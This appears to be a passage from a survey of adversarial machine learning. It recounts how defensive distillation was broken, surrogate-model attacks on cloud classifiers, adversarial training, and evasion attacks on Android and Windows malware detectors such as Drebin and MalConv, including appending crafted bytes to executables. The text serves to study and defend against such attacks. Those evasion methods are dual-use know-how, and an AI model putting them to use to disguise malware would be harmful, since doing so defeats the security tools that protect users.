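Papernot and colleagues reasoned that attackers rely on gradients, and that the gradient of the softmax contains the factor 1/T, where T is the temperature. For fixed logits, a high temperature therefore makes the probabilities less sensitive to changes in the image. They expected the second network to keep this insensitivity in its weights after the temperature returned to 1, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis.

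They tested the defence with their own attack, which drastically changes a few influential pixels, at most 112. For each of 100 images, they tried to produce each of the nine wrong labels.

| Training | Attack success on MNIST | Attack success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

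Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points at any temperature. The average share of an MNIST digit's pixels that an attacker had to change rose from 1.55% to about 14%. But the attack stopped at 112 of 784 pixels, or 14.3%, so the 14% average may mostly reflect failed attempts.

At T = 100, the gradients had almost disappeared. Their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the undefended network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become smoother. They warned that other attacks might still work, but also wrote that the defence "does not start an arms race", because they saw no obvious way for an attacker to exploit knowing about it. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign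 method.

### A flat slope and an unmoved boundary

The argument about the factor 1/T assumed fixed logits, but training changes them. Because the softmax divides the logits by 100 during training, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. When the designer resets the temperature to 1, the logits stay large but are no longer divided by 100. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the absolute values of an image's ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

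In a simplified example with only two labels, "7" and "1", a picture of a 7 has logits of 2.9 and −2.9 in the ordinary network, a gap of 5.8, and 241 and −241 in the distilled one, a gap of 482. An attacker alters the picture in equal steps, each closing a tenth of the original gap.

| Steps taken | Gap, ordinary network | Probability of "1" | Gap, distilled network | Probability of "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
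| 0 | 5.8 | 0.30% | 482 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.22 | 0.54% | 433.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 5.2% | 241 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 11 | −0.58 | 64% | −48.2 | 100% |

In the ordinary network, every step raises the probability of "1", so the attacker can tell he is moving in the right direction. In the distilled network, that probability starts at about 5 × 10⁻²¹⁰. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both the probability and its gradient to zero. The label still flips after the same ten steps, because distillation has not moved the boundary.

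Biggio and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem in 2013, when a neural network that classified PDF files seemed safe because its score barely changed far from the boundary. Papernot's team had written in their list of requirements that limiting a network's sensitivity to infinitesimal changes would not be enough.

### Copying a classifier through its answers

An attacker who cannot get a gradient from the target can use one from a surrogate model. The PDF attackers trained their surrogates on files they had collected. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker needs to collect hardly any data, because he can generate new inputs and have the target label them.

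Their attacker starts with about 100 images, submits them to the target and trains a surrogate on the labels that come back. Random noise makes poor additional queries, and surrogates trained on it learned nothing useful. Instead, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to find out which changes to each image x would most affect its score for the label that the target gave. He then adds the new image

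x + λ sign(gradient)

where λ is the size of the step, 0.1 in most of the experiments. He submits the new images, retrains the surrogate on the larger set and repeats the process. The set doubles each time, so six rounds starting from 100 images take 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 queries. The aim is to learn where the target's boundary lies, for which the surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate.

The first target was MetaMind, a company whose online service trained neural networks on data that customers uploaded. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and 36 hours later had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could not see its structure or weights, only the label it gave each image. They started one surrogate from 150 MNIST test digits and another from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop's trackpad. For Amazon's and Google's services, they used logistic regression, a linear classifier,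 as the surrogate. They made all the adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3.

| Service | Surrogate's starting images | Queries | Adversarial examples misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 150 test digits | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 100 test digits | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | 100 test digits | 800 | 88.94% |

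(The figure of 9,600 follows from the doubling rule.) The surrogate trained on hand-drawn digits read only 67% of MNIST's test digits correctly, but produced examples that fooled MetaMind's classifier more than three quarters of the time. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), which also covers the Amazon and Google attacks, reports that Amazon happened to use logistic regression, as the surrogate did. Expanding only a random sample of the images in later rounds, along with another refinement, raised the success rate against Google to 97.72% with 2,000 queries.

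These were real services, but the researchers had supplied the training data, and a change of 0.3 is plainly visible on a digit. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was a tool for training classifiers on customers' own data. Cloud Vision, Google's ready-made image recogniser, was a different target, trained on large amounts of Google's own data.

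None of the three services offered distillation, so Papernot and colleagues tested it on a network they had trained themselves. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to the distilled network, but it succeeded at every temperature they tried when they made the examples on an undistilled surrogate. The surrogate had roughly the same boundary without the huge logits, so its gradients were usable. Papernot and colleagues called this kind of defence gradient masking, because it hides the directions in which a classifier is sensitive without removing the sensitivity.

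### Carlini and Wagner's change of objective

Carlini and Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, broke distillation without a surrogate. In a short paper of July 2016, they divided the distilled network's logits by the temperature again before computing the gradient. In the two-label example, this reduces the gap from 482 to 4.82, and the attacker's first step raises the probability of "1" from 0.8% to 1.3%. With this correction and two smaller ones, Papernot's own pixel attack produced the desired wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST digits at T = 100, changing about 36 pixels on average. The same attack, which Carlini and Wagner had tuned for distilled networks, succeeded on 86% of digits against an ordinary network.

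The following month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented a more general attack that did not require the temperature. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they looked for a small change δ that would make the network give an image x a chosen label t:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ)

where c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. Szegedy's team had used the training loss for f, which depends on the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner computed f directly from the logits:

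f(x′) = max([highest zᵢ(x′) among the other labels] − zₜ(x′), −κ)

The first term is the gap between the highest score among the other labels and the score of the desired label. In the example, f starts at 482 and falls by 48.2 with every step, so the attacker always has a slope to follow. With κ = 0, the attack gains nothing by moving the image past the boundary, while a larger κ pushes it further into the region of the wrong label. They chose this function after comparing seven candidates on undefended networks, where the training loss, the usual choice until then, did worst.

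The new attack produced the desired label for every image tested, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, against networks distilled at temperature T = 100. It succeeded whether it limited the number of changed pixels, the total length of the change or the largest change to any pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1, distillation raised the average length of the change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But on MNIST a higher temperature gave no extra protection, although it had sharply reduced the older attack's success rate.

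They could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed against distilled networks after they had divided the logits by T, even though that correction should have restored its gradient.

Carlini and Wagner then confirmed the weakness by testing whether adversarial examples made on an ordinary network would also fool a distilled one. They increased κ until the ordinary network was very confident in its mistakes. At κ = 40, nearly all the examples also fooled the distilled network, while κ = 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks. This agrees with Szegedy's data on enlarged changes and with Biggio's view that an attacker should not stop at the decision boundary.

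Papernot and McDaniel later revised the method to avoid gradient masking, according to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022). The tutorial also cites an experiment in which distillation brought little or no improvement to networks that process text. Carlini and Wagner's attack later defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018).

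### More hidden gradients

Distillation was an early example of a common failure. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that the ICLR conference had accepted that year and circumvented seven. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that make ordinary gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the three types they identified:

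- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the defence includes a step such as rounding, which has no useful slope.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next because the defence randomly alters the image or the network.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds an output back in as the next input many times over, which in effect creates an extremely deep network.

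An attacker can get around each type of obstruction once he knows about it. For example, he can use a smooth approximation to the rounding step when computing the gradient, or average a random gradient over many runs. A defence that only obstructs the gradient therefore looks strong against standard attacks but fails against one designed for it.

### Training against the worst permitted change

Adversarial training held up better when the training attacks were strong enough. Papernot and colleagues had trained a network on fast-gradient examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it at ε = 0.3. The network misclassified 10% of the examples made on the network itself, but 39% of those made on a surrogate. An attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one without, so the training must have hidden some of the gradient. When they trained with ε = 0.3 instead, the rates fell to 0.9% and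 1.3%.

Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the training attack much stronger. Their method treats training as a contest between the designer, who chooses the weights θ, and an attacker, who chooses a change δᵢ to each training image xᵢ from a permitted set S. The set might contain, for instance, every change that moves no pixel by more than ε. The designer's task is to

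minimise over θ: Σᵢ [maximum of loss(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over all δᵢ in S]

where yᵢ is the correct label. This is a min-max problem, since the attacker maximises the same loss that the designer minimises. Globerson and Roweis had trained spam filters on a problem of this form in 2006, with deleted words as the permitted changes. For their linear filter, the worst deletion was easy to compute exactly. For a deep network, no practical method finds the exact maximum, so Madry's team approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This works like the gradient attack on PDF detectors, with small steps that stay within a limit, but starts from a random point near the image. The designer then updates the weights using the altered image.

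With ten steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one. The stronger attack matters because networks trained only on fast-gradient examples proved vulnerable to PGD, as *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports.

Madry and colleagues found that networks trained against PGD also resisted many other attacks, and that larger networks resisted transferred examples better. They argued that nearly all practical optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients, so a network that withstands a strong gradient attack should withstand similar attacks. Biggio credits them with the first successful use of adversarial training to protect against many attack algorithms. This result is stronger than a defence against one known attack, but it still rests on experiments and applies only to changes within S. A network trained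 to tolerate small changes to every pixel may still fail if somebody rotates the picture.

### Guarantees and failed attacks

A certified defence replaces the experiment with a proof that no permitted change can alter the answer. For a linear classifier, the proof takes one line, because the score can move by at most ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|. In the earlier example with 100,000 inputs, the weights were ±0.1, so their absolute values add up to 10,000. The score was 5 points from the threshold, so any ε below 5/10,000 = 0.0005 is safe, whatever method the attacker uses.

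Deep networks are much harder to certify. The layer-by-layer limits that Szegedy and colleagues had computed for AlexNet were too high to guarantee much. Biggio told his audience in October 2025 that exact guarantees were possible only in simple cases. In other cases, researchers run attacks and count how many fail. This gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness, because a better attack may succeed, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound.

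Implementations of the attacks are often faulty, too. Biggio described work from 2022 in which his group found incorrect implementations of PGD in widely used software libraries. A later project, AttackBench, compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks in about 1,000 configurations, because nearly every new attack was said to outperform the others. A designer who tests a defence with a broken implementation will overestimate its robustness even if the defence hides no gradients.

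Biggio summed up the field as "still small progress after 20+ years" and blamed the difficulty of reliable evaluation. The history of distillation supports his explanation, since researchers mistook an effect of numerical rounding for a nearly perfect defence. His verdict may be slightly harsh on adversarial training, which brought a real improvement against the changes it covers. But he was talking about what he called toy problems, in which the attacker's limits are defined mathematically, and even these remain unsolved. He expects the security of large language models to be even harder to evaluate, because nobody has clearly defined what a secure model would be.

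He was more hopeful about classifiers that have fewer inputs, which attackers have less freedom to change. His example was a firewall that protects websites against SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands through a web form. Training the firewall for robustness raised its resistance to disguised attacks from 40% to more than 90%.

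## Android app detectors, 2014–2020

Security researchers and people who studied image networks had each found the weakness in their own classifiers. Both groups then turned to the same malware detector for Android, the most widely used operating system for phones. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) introduced this detector, which was small enough to run on the phone itself. Android lets people install apps from unverified sources. Apps must ask for permission to do sensitive things, such as sending text messages, but many users grant whatever they ask for.

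### What Drebin measures

Every Android app contains compiled code and a manifest, a file that declares the app's parts and the access it requests. Drebin reads both without running the app and collects eight sets of text strings. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) describes a later attack on a neural network trained on the same data and gives the number of strings in each set.

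| Feature set | Source | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Manifest | The app uses the camera | 4,513 |
| Requested permissions | Manifest | It asks to send text messages | 3,812 |
| Components | Manifest | The name of a background service | 218,951 |
| Intents | Manifest | It wants to know when the phone has restarted | 6,379 |
| Restricted calls | Code | It calls a system function that requires permission | 733 |
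| Used permissions | Code | A permission that it requests and its code needs | 70 |
| Suspicious calls | Code | It reads the phone's identification number | 315 |
| Network addresses | Code | The address of a server | 310,447 |

Each string is a feature, with a value of 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. Drebin has about 545,000 features, but the average malicious app contains only 62 of them. More than half of the 545,000 are network addresses, which help little with detection because most of them occur in only one app.

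Drebin's classifier is a linear support vector machine, so an app's score f(x) is the sum of the weights of its features, as in the toy spam filter. One family of malware, FakeInstaller, hides in copies of popular apps and sends text messages to premium-rate numbers owned by its creators. Its strongest features together add 3.55 to the score: a call to a text-message function (+1.12), the permission to send messages (+0.84), the use of telephone hardware (+0.57), a call to a second message function (+0.52) and the permission to read the phone's state (+0.50). Drebin also turns the strongest features into short sentences for the user, who can then judge whether a game should be sending text messages.

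Arp and colleagues collected 123,453 harmless and 5,560 malicious apps between August 2010 and October 2012. They counted an app as malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners flagged it. After training on two thirds of the apps, Drebin detected 94% of the malware in the remaining third, at a false positive rate of 1%. Three earlier methods based on static analysis detected between 10% and 50%. Only one of the ten scanners had a higher detection rate than Drebin, at 96.4%, but all ten had false positive rates of at most 0.3%.

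Arp's team considered a 1% false-alarm rate acceptable because the average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012. That is about two false alarms for every five phones. They also suggested using Drebin to screen app markets, where one computer could check 100,000 apps in a day. At the same false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

Drebin could not reliably detect one family, Gappusin, which mainly downloads other malicious apps and so has few suspicious features of its own. Its designers wrote that attackers might also evade detection on purpose, by adding features typical of harmless apps to lower an app's score or by planting false clues in the training data. They cited *Paragraph*, the 2006 work on red herrings in worms, but didn't test either attack.

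### An image attack on yes-or-no features

The first group to try it came from research on image networks. Grosse and colleagues posted their paper in June 2016. Its authors included Papernot and McDaniel, two of the designers of defensive distillation. The group knew of no public neural network that detected malware from static features, so they trained their own on Drebin's data. Their main network had two hidden layers of 200 units each. They called its accuracy comparable to that of existing detectors, which is slightly generous. One version missed 9.7% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.3%, whereas Drebin missed 6.1% at 1%.

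They adapted an attack that changes a few influential pixels in an image, which Papernot's team had used to test distillation. App features can't be adjusted slightly as pixels can, because each one, such as a request for a permission, is either present or absent. The altered app must also still work, so they let the attacker only add features, and only in the manifest. They also capped the additions at 20 per app. The average malicious app has 62 features and a quarter have more than 83, so an average app with 20 more is still not unusually large.

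The attacker uses the gradient to estimate how strongly adding each missing manifest feature would push the network towards "harmless", then adds the one with the largest effect. A gradient is accurate only for small changes, and going from 0 to 1 is the largest change a feature can make, so the attacker recomputes the gradient after every addition. He stops when the network classifies the app as harmless or when he reaches the limit of 20 added features.

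Grosse and colleagues attacked 35 versions of the network, which differed in their layers and in the share of malware in their training batches. The table shows some of the results for malware that each network had detected before the attack.

| Units in each hidden layer | Malware in training batches | Misclassified after the attack | Features added on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 50% | 84.1% | 11.5 |
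| 200 | 40% | 81.9% | 11.5 |
| 200 and 200 | 50% | 69.4% | 13.5 |
| 200 and 200 | 30% | 63.1% | 14.5 |
| 200 and 10 | 40% | 35.3% | 17.8 |

The team claims a success rate of up to 85% in the paper's introduction and up to 80% in its conclusion. The shorter version presented in 2017 at ESORICS, a European security conference, covers only the networks with two layers of 200 units and gives rates of 63% to 69%. These lower figures are better to quote, because the higher ones come from the networks that happened to be easiest to fool. The team found no rule connecting a network's size to its resistance.

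According to the conference version, all the attacks together used only 89 of the more than 230,000 features in the manifests. About a quarter of them each appeared in over 1,000 altered apps. Lowd and Meek had found something similar with Hotmail, where a short list of good words could disguise many different spam messages.

### Defences borrowed from image networks

The team then tried several defences on the networks with two layers of 200 units. One was to give the attacker fewer features to change, but this usually backfired because each remaining feature then had more influence on the network's output. When they trained a network on manifest features alone, the attack's success rate rose to as much as 99%.

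Distillation reduced the success rate to about 40%, or 38.5% at best. On images, Papernot's team had reported about 5% or less. The lower temperature probably explains the gap. The researchers used 10 instead of 100 because the malware network lost too much accuracy at high temperatures. On small photographs, the attack had also succeeded 48% of the time after distillation at a temperature of 10. Even the modest gain on malware may be overstated, because the attack relied on the distilled network's own gradient, which distillation can hide without moving the decision boundary. The distilled networks also tended to miss more unaltered malware.

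Adversarial training did worse than distillation. The researchers added 20, 100 or 250 altered malware samples to the training data and continued training briefly. With 100 samples, the attack's success rate against one network fell from 73% to 67%, but with 250 it rose to 79%. Against another network, it fell only from 69% to 68%. The researchers describe a consistent reduction, but these figures don't clearly show one. They also report a starting rate of 63% elsewhere for a network with the same settings as the one listed at 73%, so a difference of six points means little. In the conference version, they suggest that networks trained on too many altered samples had learned to recognise one style of alteration. A single short round of retraining is also a weak test of the method, since Madry and colleagues later generated new attacks at every step of training.

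### A limit on every weight

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) proposed a different kind of defence in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*. They kept Drebin's linear classifier but changed how it learned its weights. The team included Biggio, Roli and others who had worked on the attacks on PDF detectors, as well as two of Drebin's designers, Arp and Konrad Rieck.

They started from the observation that an attacker who changes K yes-or-no features can lower the score by no more than the K largest weights added together. If no weight is larger than w_max in size, then

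f(x) − f(x′) ≤ K × w_max

An app whose score is 5 points above the threshold therefore needs at least 5/w_max changes. In the experiments, the largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary support vector machine and 0.5 in the new one, so the app would need at least 2 changes for the first and 10 for the second.

Small weights are not enough by themselves. If a designer divided every weight and the threshold by five, each app would get the same answer as before, and the attacker would need the same number of changes. The limit helps because training still demands a fixed margin between the classes. The new classifier, Sec-SVM, solves

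minimise ½ Σₖ wₖ² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), subject to a ≤ wₖ ≤ b for every feature k

Here yᵢ is +1 for malware and −1 for a harmless app, C sets how much training errors count, and a and b are the lowest and highest permitted weights. Without the limits, this is the ordinary support vector machine. The second sum penalises any training app that scores less than 1 point on the correct side of the boundary. When no single feature can contribute that full point, several features have to add up to it.

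Designers of spam filters had already tried to keep weights even using rules of thumb. Demontis and colleagues compared their method with one of these earlier methods, which averages the weights of 50 classifiers trained on random parts of the data. The largest averaged weight was about 1.

The researchers trained each classifier on 30,000 apps from Drebin's collection and kept the 10,000 most informative features. Without an attack, the averaging method detected over 96% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, and the other two were only slightly worse. The researchers then let an attacker with full knowledge of the weights add any feature and remove features found in the code. Changing two features reduced the ordinary classifier's detection rate to 60%, while Sec-SVM fell to that level only after 15 changes. The paper describes this as an improvement of "about ten times", although the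 actual ratio is 7.5.

Against ordinary Drebin, the attacker mostly added innocent features. Sec-SVM limited the weights of innocent features more tightly than those of suspicious ones, so the attacker gained more by removing suspicious features. With a limit of 0.1 for innocent features, one of the values the team tried, an attacker using additions alone would need at least 50 to close a gap of 5 points. Removing something from an app's code is much riskier than adding to its manifest, because a single mistake can stop the app from running.

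Sec-SVM takes up more space than a standard Drebin model because it needs many features with similar weights, while the standard model gives most features no weight. It also only delays the attacker. When an attacker imitated harmless apps and could change many features, the altered malware had almost the same list of features as real harmless apps, and no classifier could separate them. Demontis and colleagues concluded that the fault in that case lies in the choice of features, as Xu and colleagues had earlier concluded about PDF detectors.

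They also tested malware scrambled by DexGuard, a commercial program that protects an app's code from copying. All the classifiers still detected at least 90% of it. DexGuard leaves most of the manifest intact and wasn't designed to fool Drebin. An attacker who deliberately picks two features to change therefore reduces detection far more than a tool that rewrites much of the code without regard to the classifier.

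### From a list of features to a working app

Both teams measured success on lists of features, but a malware author needs a working app that has those features. Grosse's team argued that adding a line to a manifest is easy and harmless. Demontis's team discussed at length why the same isn't true of changing code.

Pierazzi and colleagues put the objection into mathematical terms. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ to the app's features x that makes the classifier accept x + δ. In a problem-space attack, he looks for a series of changes T to the real app z that makes the classifier accept φ(T(z)), where φ is again the step from an app to its features. For software, φ has neither an inverse nor a gradient, so he has to search among the changes he can make. He can follow the gradient in the feature space as closely as real changes allow, or try changes to the app itself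 and see which ones help, as EvadeML did with PDFs.

The series T must also meet the four constraints on attacks in the problem space. The table compares the attack by Grosse's team with each constraint, and the last row shows the attack's weakness.

| Constraint | What it requires | Additions to the manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make every change automatically | He can only add entries |
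| Preserved semantics | The altered app passes the same tests of its behaviour as the original | New entries don't interfere with existing functions |
| Plausibility | A person who inspects the app finds nothing odd | At most 20 new entries |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The changes survive routine processing that involves no machine learning | A tool can find permissions that the app never uses |

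EvadeML used a sandbox to check that altered PDFs preserved the semantics of the originals. An attacker may choose a stricter test. For example, if he also wants to evade a detector that monitors apps as they run, the altered app has to leave the same record of activity as the original.

The fourth constraint is a serious problem for attacks that add permissions. Drebin already works out which of the requested permissions an app's code needs, so its designer could make it ignore the rest. Pierazzi and colleagues found other faults in two earlier attacks on real programs. One left traces that simple checks could detect. The other might change what the app did, which could explain why so many of the altered apps failed.

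"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" (2020) presents an attack that uses software transplantation, which moves working code from one program into another. The transplanted code brings all its features with it, including unwanted ones. Suppose the attacker needs a feature with a weight of −2, and the code containing it also has features with weights of +0.5 and −0.3. The app's malware score then falls by 1.8 instead of 2. The attacker therefore has to judge each piece of code by its total effect on the score.

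This weakens the case for limiting the weights. Demontis and colleagues had argued that an attacker who must change many features may be unable to do so without breaking the malware. Their argument is persuasive if he has to change the features one at a time, but one transplanted part can change many at once. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that a cap on the number of changed features, such as the 20 in the attack on the neural network, matters less for real programs than for lists of features. People don't look at an app's list of 545,000 zeros and ones, so changes to it don't have to be small to escape notice, as changes to an image do.

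"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" (2020) described an attack tested on 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. The attack evaded both Drebin and Sec-SVM, and automatically produced thousands of altered apps in an average of a few minutes each. The researchers concluded that criminals could offer such disguises as a service and that existing defences were not sufficient. Both detectors analyse apps without running them, so the experiment doesn't show how well the altered apps would evade a detector that runs them. The researchers shared their code and data only with other researchers, through a private repository.

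### New malware and old training data

A detector can also fail without anyone attacking it, because malware changes. Drebin's 94% detection rate is weak evidence of how well it would handle newer malware, because its designers split their apps at random, and the training data included apps newer than some of those in the test. Testing a detector on files newer than its training data can give much worse results. Šrndić and Laskov's PDF detector, for example, missed far more malware in its weekly trial than in the laboratory.

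In an experiment closer to real use, Arp and colleagues removed each of the 20 largest malware families from the training data in turn and tested whether Drebin could still detect it. Drebin had difficulty because it had no samples from which to learn the family's typical features. Putting back ten samples of each family raised the average detection rate by more than 25%, and Drebin then detected every sample from three of the families. Members of a family are often the same app with slight modifications, so a few examples help greatly in detecting the rest. The high detection rate in the main test therefore depended largely on having samples from the same families in the training data.

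Daoudi, Allix and colleagues observe in *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN* that evaluations of Android malware detectors usually report how many apps are classified correctly but seldom examine why the detectors should be trusted. They add that several studies have found biases in the data sets and methods used to produce those figures.

One response is continuous learning, in which a detector keeps learning from new apps after its release. *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (2025), a comparison of traditional and deep-learning detectors, cites 2023 work on this approach. Drebin's designers had already recommended frequent retraining, with careful cleaning of the training data to limit poisoning.

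## Windows malware detectors, 2017–2021

Drebin and the PDF detectors classified files by features that their designers had chosen, and attackers exploited those choices. In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017), Raff, Barker and colleagues tried to do without hand-chosen features. Their neural network, MalConv, reads the raw bytes of a Windows program and learns what to measure. They also wanted to avoid feature-extraction programs, which are hard to write and need constant maintenance because malware often breaks the rules of the file format.

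### A network that reads bytes

MalConv reads the first 2 megabytes of a file and pads shorter files to that length with a special value. It divides the file into 500-byte windows. Each of its 128 filters, which are pattern detectors learned in training, gives every window a value, and MalConv keeps only each filter's highest value. The last layers turn those 128 values into a probability that the file is malware.

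At most 128 of roughly 4,200 windows therefore affect the answer, wherever they are in the file. Raff and colleagues wanted position not to matter because a program's parts can appear in almost any order. They kept the highest value rather than the average because a single suspicious passage in a long, ordinary program would hardly change an average.

Raff and colleagues trained MalConv on 2 million files from an antivirus company. With harmless and malicious files counting equally, its accuracy was 90.9% on test files from the same company and 94.0% on a collection from other sources. An older method, which looks for exact short sequences of bytes, reached 91.6% on the company's files but only 82.6% on the others. Changing one byte of a sequence is also enough to hide it from the older method. Raff and colleagues wrote that MalConv "would require considerably more work to circumvent", but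 did not test this with an attack.

### The EMBER model

Anderson and Roth (2018) continued to use hand-chosen features in *EMBER*. They worked for the security company Endgame and wanted to give researchers a shared collection of Windows files, which the field lacked. Copyright protects most harmless programs, and distributing malware is risky, so they published features extracted from 1.1 million files instead of the files themselves. The features include the functions a program imports, the names and sizes of its sections, how often each byte value occurs, and statistics about its readable text.

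The dataset came with a classifier that turns these features into 2,351 numbers and passes them to 100 decision trees. Gradient boosting trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the sum of the earlier trees' outputs. Anderson and Roth also trained MalConv on the files used to build the dataset and compared it with this classifier.

| | EMBER's decision trees | MalConv |
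|---|---|---|
| Malware detected, false positive rate below 0.1% | 92.99% | 92.2% |
| Malware detected, false positive rate below 1% | 98.2% | 97.3% |
| Numbers adjusted in training | Under 10,000 | About 1 million |
| Training time | 3 hours, after 20 hours of extracting features | 10 days on two graphics processors |

The decision trees scored higher by less than one percentage point, with default settings and far less computation. Both sets of figures are inflated because the dataset leaves out disputed cases. Anderson and Roth counted a file as harmless only if no antivirus scanner flagged it and as malicious only if more than 40 did. They called the dataset "relatively 'easy'" for this reason.

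### Why a byte has no small change

An attack on an image network can make every pixel slightly brighter or darker. Bytes also take values from 0 to 255, but neighbouring values need not have similar meanings. In ordinary text, 65 stands for "A", 66 for "B" and 97 for "a", so "A" is numerically closer to "B" than to "a". Elsewhere in the file, 65 might be part of an instruction or the program's icon. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), a survey of attacks on Windows detectors, describes bytes as categorical data with no defined distance between values. Changing a byte by 1 is no safer than changing it by 100, and either can stop the program from running.

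MalConv's designers faced the same problem, because a network that computes directly with byte values would treat 65 and 66 as nearly the same. MalConv therefore begins with an embedding, a table that assigns each byte value a point in eight-dimensional space. Training sets the positions of the points, so the distances between them can reflect how the network uses the bytes.

The embedding also helps an attacker. MalConv's score has no gradient with respect to a byte, because a table lookup is not a smooth operation, but it does have a gradient with respect to the eight numbers the lookup returns. Following that gradient usually leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any byte, so the attacker has to choose one of the 256 points that do.

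Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, found a workable rule for choosing. Let z be the point of the current byte, n the direction (of length 1) in which the malware score falls fastest, and mᵢ the point of byte value i. For every value they compute

sᵢ = n·(mᵢ − z) and dᵢ = ‖mᵢ − (z + sᵢn)‖

sᵢ measures how far the new byte would move in the desired direction, and dᵢ measures how far it would deviate from that direction. Among the values with a positive sᵢ, the attack picks the one with the smallest dᵢ.

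Suppose that the space has two dimensions, z is at (0, 0) and n is (1, 0). A byte at (2, 0.1) has s = 2 and d = 0.1, while one at (0.5, 1) has s = 0.5 and d = 1, so the attacker chooses the first. A byte at (−1, 0) has d = 0, but the attacker rejects it because s = −1, which means it lies in the wrong direction. The chosen byte may be far from z, so the attacker recomputes the gradient and repeats the procedure, as in the attack on Android's yes-or-no features.

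### Ten thousand added bytes

Kolosnjaji and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the attacks on PDF and Android detectors, changed only bytes they had appended to the end of a program. Windows ignores such bytes, so the malware still works. The researchers trained their own copy of MalConv on half of a collection of 13,195 files and attacked it with full knowledge of its weights.

Adding 10,000 bytes let 60% of 200 malicious programs evade the researchers' copy of MalConv. Adding the same number of random bytes had little effect. The researchers describe the additions as less than 1% of the bytes, but they are counting all of the million bytes that the network read, including padding. A 100,000-byte program would grow by 10%.

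They acknowledged that their training set was small and that their network read only half as much of each file as the original network did, both of which may have made evasion easier. Adding data only at the end of the file, however, made evasion harder. The gradient was much larger near the beginning, so they expected changes there to have more effect.

### The training set changes the result

In *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018), Suciu, Coull and Johns tested how much such results depend on the training data. Coull and Johns worked for the security company FireEye, which gave the team access to 12.5 million training files. They compared a network trained on all of these with one trained on 8,598 files, about the size of Kolosnjaji's collection, and with the MalConv model released alongside EMBER. Their own gradient attack computes all the added bytes in a single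 step, like the fast gradient sign method for images. The table shows how many of 400 malicious programs evaded each network with 10,000 bytes added.

| Bytes added | Trained on 8,598 files | Trained on EMBER's files | Trained on 12.5 million files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copied from harmless programs | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Computed in one gradient step | 1% | 33% | 71% |

The gradient attack was most successful against the network with the most training data. The network trained on the small dataset was a poor detector, with an accuracy of 73% against 89% for the one trained on the large dataset. Suciu and colleagues think it had overfitted, which would explain why copied passages sometimes fooled it and why its gradient was of little use to the attacker. The network with more data had learned more about sequences of bytes, so a single gradient gave the attacker more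 information. Experiments on small datasets can therefore underestimate an attack as well as overestimate it.

They also rebuilt the attack by Kolosnjaji and colleagues, but none of the programs they altered evaded detection. The only difference they knew of between the two versions was the value used for padding. They noticed that some of the added bytes kept cycling through the same values instead of settling. Neither observation fully explains why the evasion rate fell from 60% to zero. The original result therefore shows that the attack can work, but 60% is a poor estimate of how well it works in general.

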